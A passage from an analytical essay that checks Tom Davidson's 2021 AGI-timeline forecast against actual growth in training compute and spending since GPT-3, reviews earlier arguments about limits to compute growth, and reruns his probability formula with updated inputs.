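| Aggressive | $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

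Davidson thought $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investment had produced promising and profitable results. The aggressive scenario is therefore partly a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and the isolated forecaster is not allowed to use that kind of evidence.

### The largest runs since GPT-3

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used 5 × 10²⁵. With steady growth, the aggressive scenario reaches GPT-4's level in 2025 and the conservative one in 2029. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 followed that summer, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

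Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3, a growth rate of 4.3 times a year. Grok 4, released in 2025, already had three-quarters of the compute in Davidson's conservative scenario for 2036. It also had 17 times the aggressive path's level for 2025 and more than 70 times the central path's. The estimate relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague, but at this growth rate a twofold error would shift the dates by only about half a year.

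Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models as a group has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If the compute of the largest run kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would pass the conservative level in autumn 2025, the central level in the first half of 2027 and the aggressive level around 2030.

Growth may well slow before then. Since 2018, according to Epoch AI, the chips used for the largest runs have become about 1.4 times faster each year, developers have used about 1.7 times as many of them, and runs have lasted about 1.5 times as long. Runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, and there are economic reasons not to make them longer. Without longer runs, training compute would grow roughly 2.5 times a year. The total computing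 power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at the same rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Growth of 2.5 times a year would still be too fast for Davidson's scenarios. If nobody had trained anything larger than Grok 4 by September 2026 and the largest run then grew at that rate, it would pass the conservative level around the start of 2027, the central level in 2029 and the aggressive level in 2034. For the largest run of 2036 to stay below the central level, growth from September 2026 would have to average less than 1.3 times a year. Davidson's price assumption gives growth of 1.33 times a year even with constant spending, so developers would have to stop raising their budgets for a decade.

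### Spending and hardware prices

Davidson could have gone wrong on how much developers would spend or on how quickly compute would get cheaper. Telling these errors apart requires measuring costs the same way at the start and end of the period. Some estimates use the price of renting the chips, some use the amortised cost (the share of the hardware's value that a run uses up, plus electricity), and some use the full purchase price of the cluster. The $4.6 million figure for GPT-3 matches a widely repeated estimate of what the run would have cost on rented cloud hardware. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s by a rental price of about $2 an hour and got $490 million. Its amortised estimate is also $490 million, so the choice between these two methods hardly matters for Grok 4.

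| | Davidson's central scenario, 2020–2036 | GPT-3 to Grok 4, 2020–2025, at rental prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | 217-fold (1.4 times a year) | 107-fold (2.5 times a year) |
| Compute per dollar | 100-fold (1.3 times a year) | 16-fold (1.7 times a year) |
| Compute of the largest run | 22,000-fold (1.9 times a year) | 1,700-fold (4.3 times a year) |

In orders of magnitude, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the gap between Grok 4 and the central path, and cheaper compute for the other 30%. After five years, the largest run cost about half of the $1 billion that the central scenario allowed for 2036. Grok 4 cost nearly five times Davidson's conservative 2036 budget of $100 million, and it used slightly less compute than that scenario only because the budget would be spent at lower 2036 prices.

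His price assumption held up better. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, in constant dollars. At that rate, the gain over sixteen years would be about 600-fold, which is more than he assumed, but by less than a factor of ten. Performance per dollar stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 1.7 in the table is less informative about hardware prices than the 49%, because it compares only two runs and depends on how busy each developer kept its chips.

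The spending trend does not depend on the choice of these two runs. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This is close to the 2.5 between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and well above the 1.9 in Davidson's aggressive scenario. Dror Poleg's inflation-adjusted chart of Epoch AI's data, in *The price of the frontier*, shows the amortised cost of the most expensive run rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4. If spending kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the largest run would cost $1 billion by spring 2026 and $100 billion in 2031.

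Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use a $200 billion cluster, which is twice the spending in Davidson's aggressive scenario. The two figures are not comparable, because $200 billion is the purchase price of the hardware, and a run that occupies the cluster for a few months uses up only part of its value.

### Whether growth accelerated after 2021

The growth in training compute that exceeded Davidson's scenarios continued a long-standing trend that had already slowed somewhat. Epoch AI analysed models released up to May 2024 and found that the compute of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by compute when they came out, grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to 2024. The rate was 6.9 before GPT-3 and 4.2 after about 2018. Davidson's scenarios assumed that growth would slow much further, to between 1.6 and 2.5 times a year.

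Epoch AI also tested for acceleration in a wider set of notable models. It compared steady exponential growth with a change of rate, a sudden jump and growth that keeps speeding up, and none of the alternatives was reliably better. It estimated growth since February 2022 at 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8, which is too wide to rule out a modest acceleration or slowdown. The slowdown around 2018 is better supported, though its size depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are counted, two game-playing systems that used an unusual amount of compute for their time. Epoch AI left them out, and including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Davidson's measure, the largest run so far, is especially sensitive to such outliers because a single run can set it for years.

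Extrapolating from GPT-3 at fourfold growth a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, close to the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Someone who had only the data from before GPT-3 would have been less sure of the rate, since training compute had grown about threefold a year for notable models and about sevenfold for frontier models. Over the five years after GPT-3, these rates give from 7 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 is near the middle of that range on a log scale. Over sixteen years, even the lower rate gives 10³¹ FLOP, about twenty times the aggressive scenario, though there were reasons in 2021 to doubt that such a trend could last that long.

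Two related quantities did grow unusually fast. The compute used to train the largest language models grew about tenfold a year on average between mid-2017 and May 2024. It grew faster than that until around mid-2020, when these models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and then slowed to about fivefold a year, so this burst ended before Davidson's report. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of that hardware did not go into any single training run, so this growth barely appears in the data on the largest runs.

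### The record since 2025

According to Epoch AI, Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in September 2026, fourteen months after the model's release. If nobody has trained anything larger, average growth in the largest run's compute since GPT-3 falls from 4.3 to about 3.2 times a year. But the leading developers no longer disclose the compute behind their main models, so larger runs could just as easily have gone unreported, and outsiders may no longer be able to follow the largest run with any confidence.

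Epoch AI infers the training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. This is reasonable for judging whether a model probably exceeds a regulatory threshold, but it can't show whether compute growth has continued. It assumes the relationship between compute and performance that such a test would need to examine, so a higher score due to a better training method would be mistaken for more compute.

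There is also evidence of a real change in how developers use compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a new way of improving models after their main training. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then train it further (post-training), for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Until 2024 most models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Techniques that appeared around September 2024 made post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

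Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it can get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could not simply apply the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale, because larger models make every experiment slower and more expensive, and competition left it little time. So it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

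This saving is partly a one-off. Scaling up post-training took little extra compute because it began as a small share of the total, and in September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that developers could increase it about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as the rest of training, and increasing it further would mean increasing the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, at least for a while, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no larger run is on record, so that prediction remains unconfirmed.

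Even before this, the largest runs had begun to differ from the runs that produced the best models. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. So the developer with the best system may now have trained it with far less compute than the largest run used.

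### One run as a stand-in for all research compute

These changes show a weakness in Davidson's use of the largest training run as a proxy for total research compute. GPT-5's training run was not the largest to date, so it adds nothing to his measure of compute.

The final training run is a small part of what a company spends on developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, when the total was about $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the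 spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Because a trial is a percentage increase, Davidson's stand-in would be exact if the final run's share of research compute stayed constant, even at a low level. But the share can change. OpenAI's research compute spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the final run for its main model probably shrank. A rule based on total research compute would have counted 2025 as a year of substantial growth at OpenAI. The breakdowns go back only to 2024, so they cannot be used to tell whether total research compute grew faster or slower than the largest run between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

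The best evidence on total compute covers individual companies and includes the compute they use to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, so the compute for them grew more slowly than the total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even after allowing for a rising share spent on customers, neither company's growth looks like the slowdown in Davidson's scenarios.

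Counting only the largest run also ignores how many organisations train near the frontier. On current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Davidson's rule leaves out nearly all of these training runs. The omission matters a lot if each run is a separate chance to find something new, but much less if companies mostly repeat one another's work.

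The leading laboratories have been able to expand their total compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown because they started with a small share of that supply. As their share rises, Epoch AI notes, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make. Switching to total research compute would therefore fix the problem with GPT-5, but it would not justify projecting growth of four or five times a year to 2036.

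### Researchers

The other input in Davidson's report, the number of people working on AI, is much harder to check. He based his figure of 11% growth a year on counts of papers, and public data on researchers are still poor. Epoch AI counts notable models, which it selects for being highly cited, state of the art, widely used or historically important. Their number has grown by about 12% a year since 2010, close to Davidson's figure, or by 18% for models with known training compute. But this count is a weak guide to the size of the field, because it depends on what Epoch AI's staff consider notable and misses growth in the size of teams. The count also fell slightly after 2021, perhaps only because information about recent models arrives late.

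Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have almost certainly grown much faster than 11% a year, and Cottier and colleagues found that staff and AI chips were the two biggest costs of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. But Davidson's rule counts the whole field, including universities and many other companies, and these laboratories employ a small part of it. The rule also gives a year of work by someone designing GPT-4 the same weight as a year by anyone else, so it would not reflect a concentration of the best researchers in a few well-equipped laboratories.

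A large error in the assumed 11% growth in researchers would have mattered little so far, because the rule counts growth in all the researcher-years since the field began. Suppose the number of researchers had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and then by 22%. After five years, total researcher-years would be 1.89 times their 2020 level instead of 1.69 times. Counting each 1% increase as a trial, that is 64 trials instead of 52. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew by about 745 such steps, compared with about 320 on the central scenario's steady path.

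## What was known in 2021 about how long compute growth could last

A forecaster can judge the evidence well and still be badly wrong, so Davidson's spending levels for the largest training run of 2036 ($100 million, $1 billion and $100 billion) should be judged by what people knew in March 2021. By then, people had been arguing for almost three years about how long the growth in compute could last. Most of those who did the arithmetic expected a slowdown. Growth did slow, but much less than many of them expected.

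### The trend from 2012 to 2018

The argument started with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold each year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years, matching the long-run trend in chip power known as Moore's law.

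OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It thought this could continue for several more years, because the hardware behind the largest runs had cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to serve models to customers, and could move some of those chips to training. OpenAI conceded that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to last another five years on existing types of hardware.

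*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two developments in 2020 that strengthened the case for growth. OpenAI researchers derived equations for the minimum compute needed to train a language model of a given size, so developers could estimate the cost of a much larger model before building it. OpenAI also trained GPT-3, which could write passable program code and simple music although nobody had set out to teach it either. This gave developers in 2021 some reason to expect new abilities from larger training runs.

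Davidson cited the equations in a note as an example of the claim that compute drives progress in AI. He also wrote that spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He called $100 million by 2036 conservative because of this growth and because GPT-3 had already come within about one and a half orders of magnitude of that amount.

On the trend that Davidson quoted, the cost of the largest training run would grow tenfold every two years, from GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020 to $100 million in early 2023, $1 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion in early 2029. It would reach his conservative level thirteen years earlier than he forecast and his central level eleven years earlier. He had to assume that the trend would break, and by 2021 there were good arguments that it would.

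### The arithmetic of the spending limit

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to keep up with OpenAI's trend. The answer depends on how much the largest training run costs now, how fast that cost is rising, and the most anyone could spend.

Compute in the largest run was growing tenfold about every 0.97 years. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on more recent data. From these rates, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His inputs actually give 1.05 to 1.3 years, so growth would reach its limit slightly sooner.) He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it.

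Carey set the spending ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. He set the ceiling for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. An increase from $10 million to $20 billion is 3.3 orders of magnitude, so companies could follow the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government could follow it for five to six. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, that would add three or four years, so Carey's full range was 3.5 to 10 years. He offered these as upper limits, because the trend would stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful than investors hoped.

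AI Impacts also accepted that the trend would run into physical and financial limits within the decade, and warned against reading OpenAI's data as a sign that far more capable systems were coming soon. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that progress was becoming infeasible because the compute it required was growing faster than hardware was improving.

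Lohn and Musser published their version in January 2022, too late for Davidson, though almost everything in it could have been worked out a year earlier. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and priced it at about $450 each on Google's cloud. OpenAI's trend line put the largest run at the end of 2021 at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. The line then passes the cost of some famous projects very quickly:

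| Date on OpenAI's trend line | Cost of the largest run | Comparable spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The whole of US GDP |

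Cheaper computation hardly changes these dates. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, faster than the recent rate, the largest run would cost more than US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. The supply of chips gives a similar deadline. If the trend continued, the largest run at the end of 2025 would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If Lohn and Musser had underestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten, the deadline would have moved by only one year, because compute was growing tenfold each year on this trend.

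Lohn and Musser's central claim held up well. They expected the compute trend to break within two or three years at the latest, if it had not done so already, and nobody has come close to keeping up with it. The trend line reached about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021, and no model used that much compute until Grok-3 in February 2025. By the time Grok 4 came out that summer, the trend line was at about a thousand times Grok 4's compute. Five more years of the trend, as Brockman forecast, would have meant 200,000-fold growth. GPT-4, released nearly five years after his forecast, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

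The argument from spending ceilings failed when people used it to predict what would happen after growth slowed. A ceiling shows that a growth rate cannot last, but it does not show how fast compute will grow afterwards, or that the new rate will be anywhere near Moore's law. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, more slowly, but they also expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on "massive increases in compute usage". They therefore advised the US government to put talent ahead of computing power. But the compute used in the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, and spending on them remained well below every ceiling. Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, about 2.5% of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company might spend on one run.

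Carey's $20 billion ceiling on what a private company could spend also looks too low now. He based it on the research budgets of 2017. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was spending on compute at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, though that pays for far more than one training run.

Lohn and Musser also thought that communication between chips might stop the growth before cost did. Developers already had to spread a single model over hundreds of processors, and some experts doubted that they could spread models like GPT-3 much further. The worry was reasonable in 2021, but engineers found ways around the problem. Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 28,000 chips running for a year.

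These limits lay far above Davidson's central scenario, so neither money nor chips would have prevented the largest run from passing that level long before 2036. At tenfold growth every two years, the largest run would reach 1% of US GDP, about $200 billion, only around 2030. That limit is a good reason to cap a 2036 forecast somewhere above $100 billion, but not to expect $1 billion. Carey cites Google's 2017 research budget of $16.6 billion, of which a $100 million run would have taken 0.6% and a $1 billion run 6%. By Lohn and Musser's figures, a run costing over $2 billion needed about 0.2% of the AI chips that went into data centres in a year.

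### Whether the trend had already broken

A better argument for expecting slow growth was that growth had already slowed. Alex Lyzhov made this case in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (April 2021), a few weeks after Davidson's report came out. He estimated the compute behind the largest recent experiments and found that the record had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, and GPT-3 used about 3,640. Returning to the trend would have required a run about a hundred times larger than GPT-3, which he thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

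All the runs Lyzhov used were public when Davidson wrote, so he could in principle have seen the stall. Spending may have stalled even more than compute. According to Carey, AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at the prices Google charged the public for its chips, although Google's own cost was probably about a tenth of that. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million at rental prices. Spending on the largest run had therefore either barely risen or fallen by a factor of seven, depending on which price you use for AlphaGo Zero.

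If training compute doubled every three years until 2036, a training run that year would use only about 10²⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's conservative scenario, the run uses about fifty times as much, which would have seemed optimistic to someone who relied only on the three most recent years.

The estimates for those years were uncertain, as readers of Lyzhov's post pointed out. For AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the game StarCraft II, Lyzhov had 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An earlier calculation, which assumed that 600 agents had each trained for two weeks, had given 2.4 × 10²⁴, enough to put the trend roughly back on course. Lyzhov replied that this misread DeepMind's description, since the agents had trained one after another, and that he took his own figures from DeepMind's later paper. Another reader thought Lyzhov's figure was three times too high because he had confused chips with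 the boards that hold them. The lower figures look better supported, but the fortyfold spread shows how much a single record can depend on guesses.

Another comment mentioned the essayist Gwern Branwen's suggestion that the stall might be temporary and due to disruptions in the supply of chips. Lohn and Musser describe the same shortage, with graphics chips selling for two or three times their list price.

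AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual starting point. Epoch AI notes that most of its compute went into playing games against itself to generate data, which is not how most AI systems are trained. Without the two AlphaGo systems, growth slowed after 2018 but did not stall. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that it slowed because researchers in the early 2010s were using far less compute than they could easily have obtained, and this slack ran out at around 10²² FLOP, when training runs began to need large dedicated clusters. That explanation came later, but anyone could have seen in March 2021 that the stall depended on a single Go program.

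Lyzhov was therefore right that the 3.4-month trend had ended. The run he said was missing would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used close to that amount and came only about two years later than the old trend implied.

### Cotra's spending forecast

Davidson took his $100 billion figure from the high end of a forecast in Cotra's 2020 draft report. Cotra forecast the price of compute and the cost of the largest training run separately, then combined them to estimate how much compute someone could afford.

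Her best guess was that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars, with $300 million as a conservative alternative. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years after that. She estimated that spending would double about every two years from 2025 to 2040, based on how much companies would be willing to spend on a whole project and what share of that would go to the final run. Spending would then grow more slowly until the largest run cost 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and after that it would grow with the economy, at about 3% a year.

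Cotra's best guess for 2025 was thus the same as Davidson's central assumption for 2036, and her conservative figure for 2025 was three times his for 2036. If spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, the largest run of 2036 costs about $45 billion. If it doubles every 2.5 years, as some readers summarise her forecast, that run costs about $21 billion.

Davidson and Cotra were answering slightly different questions, which is the best defence of Davidson's lower figure. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Cotra's reasoning assumes companies can see that a transformative model is within reach. Its author considered this an upper bound rather than a median, thought $1 billion by 2025 too high, and settled on $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative estimate and her best guess. When Cotra revisited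 the forecast in 2022, she became a little less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025. Davidson's isolated forecaster has even less reason to assume that investors will see such a model within reach.

Cotra's forecast of training compute did well for 2025. Her central spending figure of a billion dollars, at the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar she expected, would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast was close because two errors nearly cancelled. Grok 4 cost $490 million, or around $400 million in 2020 dollars, which is between her conservative and central figures, but its developers got about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, more than twice what she had expected.

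Cotra's growth rates look less accurate than her forecast for 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. (The Davidson model seems to be a later one, not the 2021 report.) Cotra's forecast for 2025 could still succeed because she put most of the increase in spending before that year and expected growth to slow sharply afterwards. Doubling every two years means growing 1.4 times a year, whereas spending between GPT-3 and Grok 4 grew 2.5 times a year. So in the short run, Davidson would have done better to use Cotra's figures unchanged.

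### What other forecasters expected

If well-informed people with more evidence had made the same mistake, that would count in Davidson's favour. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks whose participants included specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, nineteen months after Davidson's report and a month before ChatGPT came out.

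Several of the questions matched Cotra's inputs, including one on the lowest price of computing power at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The institute compared the two sets of numbers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters' median answers appear to imply that the largest training run would cost about $35 million in the middle of the decade, with spending doubling every 8.4 years after that. At that rate the largest run of 2036 would cost just under $90 million, which is below even Davidson's conservative scenario.

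The table compares these forecasts with the actual cost of Grok 4. Davidson's 2025 figures again assume steady growth, and the 2036 figures for Cotra and the superforecasters extend their growth rates from 2025.

| Forecast of the largest run's cost | 2025 | 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | $35 million | about $90 million |
| Davidson, conservative (2021) | $12 million | $100 million |
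| Davidson, central (2021) | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Davidson, aggressive (2021) | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Cotra, best guess (2020) | $1 billion | $21–45 billion |
| Tenfold every two years from GPT-3 | $1.5 billion | above 1% of US GDP from about 2030 |
| Grok 4, actual | $490 million | |

The superforecasters' spending forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 14, and GPT-4 had probably already cost more than that when it appeared five months after the tournament closed. They did better on hardware, where they seem to have expected about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, closer to the real figure than Cotra's estimate. Like Davidson, they were mainly wrong about how much companies would be willing to spend. Even at the time, the Effective Altruism Forum post agreed with Cotra rather than the superforecasters about the growth of spending.

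Specialists also still expected growth to return to a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which drew on a 2022 analysis, found that training compute had doubled every six months since the rise of deep learning. Epoch AI nevertheless took up the argument of Carey and of Lohn and Musser that no trend could exceed Moore's law by so much for many years. It considered when growth would slow, and noted that once budgets grew only as fast as the economy, compute might take even longer to double than the 20 months that was usual before deep learning.

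### Whether $100 million and $1 billion were reasonable

Davidson's low end of $100 million was reasonable. The cost of the largest training run rose tenfold about every ten years, from his figure of one dollar in 1956 to the cost of GPT-3 in 2020, and another sixteen years at that rate gives about $210 million. The trend over the three years before his report suggested a lower figure, and the superforecasters, who knew more, went lower still. His stated reason for calling $100 million a low end was also sound, since the 2012 to 2018 trend would have passed it within three years.

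He gave too much weight to the assumption that spending growth would almost stop soon after 2020, which made up half of his average for the compute rules. There was evidence of a stall, but it came from a few training runs and a period of chip shortages, and the economic limits on spending were well above $100 million.

Davidson's $1 billion was too low for a central estimate, though how much too low depends on how far you trust Cotra. Her forecast implied a figure 20 to 45 times higher for 2036, but it assumed investors would see transformative AI coming, and Davidson could fairly discount it. The midpoint on a log scale between her figure and the $210 million from the long-run average is $2 billion to $3 billion. The log midpoint of Davidson's own range is also about $3 billion. So even a cautious forecaster in 2021 would have put the central estimate two or three times higher. One who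 thought that GPT-3 and the scaling equations would attract investors had good grounds for putting it ten times higher.

Davidson's spending range was wide enough. It covered a factor of a thousand, and its upper end was within a factor of a few of the 1%-of-GDP ceiling that Carey and Cotra both used. But his compute range was too narrow, because he used the same hundredfold fall in price for every scenario. The evidence supported a hundredfold fall as a central figure. Lohn and Musser cite a doubling of compute per dollar every 2.3 years since the 1940s, which gives about 120-fold over sixteen years. But they also cite doubling times of three to five years for the 2010s, which give only 9- to 40-fold, and they found that Nvidia's best chip of 2020 offered just 5% more computation per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Carey's long-run trend gives 10,000-fold.

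If Davidson had allowed for a tenfold error in either direction on price, his scenarios for 2036 would have run from about 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, instead of the 6 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁹ he published.

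## The 2021 calculation rerun with the actual compute

If Davidson had known in 2021 how fast training compute would grow, his formula would have given roughly 9% to 12% for AGI by 2036 instead of 7% to 8%. The reruns below are new calculations, not Davidson's, that keep his formula and weights but change the inputs. They are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point so that readers can check the steps, though Davidson thinks only the first digit of such figures is meaningful.

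### Reproducing the central estimate

Each rule divides the effort to come by the sum of the effort for even odds, the effort so far and the effort to come. In the central mixture the largest training run grows from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 6.5 × 10²⁷ in 2036, which is 4.34 orders of magnitude. The three compute rules then give

- exchange rate, X = 5: 4.34 / (27.34 + 17.66 + 4.34) = 8.8%
- lifetime learning: 4.34 / (18.19 + 17.66 + 4.34) = 10.8%
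- evolutionary: 4.34 / (20 + 2.48 + 4.34) = 16.2%

Calendar years give 4.2% and researcher-years 8.0%, as before.

Each rule's new weight is its initial weight times the chance of no AGI by 2020 under that rule, divided by the total for all the rules so that the weights add up to 100%. Under the exchange-rate rule, for example, the chance of no AGI was 27.34/45.00, or 61%, which reduces its initial weight of 5% to 3.0%. The reduced weights of all the rules add up to 75.8%, so the exchange-rate rule's new weight is 3.0/75.8, or 4.0%.

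In his appendix, Davidson gives the exchange-rate rule a weight of 5% and lifetime learning 10%, the reverse of the earlier reconstruction. Using his weights raises the total from 7.3% to 7.4%, compared with his published 7.5%. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation assuming that the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold every year.

| Rule | Initial weight | Weight after 2020 | Chance by 2036, $1 billion run | Points added | Chance by 2036, fivefold growth | Points added |
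| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 30% | 32.6% | 4.2% | 1.4 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 2.1 | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5% | 4.0% | 8.8% | 0.4 | 19.9% | 0.8 |
| Compute, lifetime learning | 10% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 0.7 | 23.8% | 1.6 |
| Compute, evolutionary | 15% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 2.8 | 33.2% | 5.9 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13.2% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
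| Mixture | 100% | 100% | | 7.4% | | 11.7% |

### A forecaster who knew about the compute

Epoch AI measured fivefold annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. Sixteen years at that rate would add 16 × 0.699, or 11.2 orders of magnitude, and bring the largest run to about 4.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, seven million times the compute in Davidson's central scenario. The probability of AGI under each compute rule roughly doubles, but the mixture's probability rises only from 7.4% to 11.7%, and about 70% of that increase comes from the evolutionary rule.

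At the price Davidson assumed for 2036, such a run would cost about $7 quadrillion, which nobody could pay. The fivefold case is therefore a test of the formula, and a fair forecast would assume slower growth. If growth drops to twofold a year after 2030, the largest run gains 8.8 orders of magnitude and the mixture gives 10.4%. It would be more realistic to start from the actual record, with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP still the largest run at the end of 2026, and then assume growth of 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the supply of AI chips. The largest run then gains 7.2 orders of magnitude by 2036, and the mixture gives 9.4%. That run would cost roughly $50 billion if hardware keeps improving at its recent rate.

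The number of researchers may also have grown faster than the 11% a year that Davidson assumed. If it grew by 11% a year until 2020 and then by 21%, the highest rate among his sources, total researcher-years would rise twelvefold by 2036 instead of fivefold. The researcher rule would then give 11.4% instead of 8.0%. With fivefold growth in compute as well, the mixture would give 12.6%.

| Growth of the largest run | Orders of magnitude, 2020–2036 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Orders of magnitude, 2026–2036 | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2026 |
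| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's central path | 4.3 | 7.4% | 2.7 | 4.5% |
| Actual to 2026, then 2.5-fold a year | 7.2 | 9.4% | 4.0 | 5.2% |
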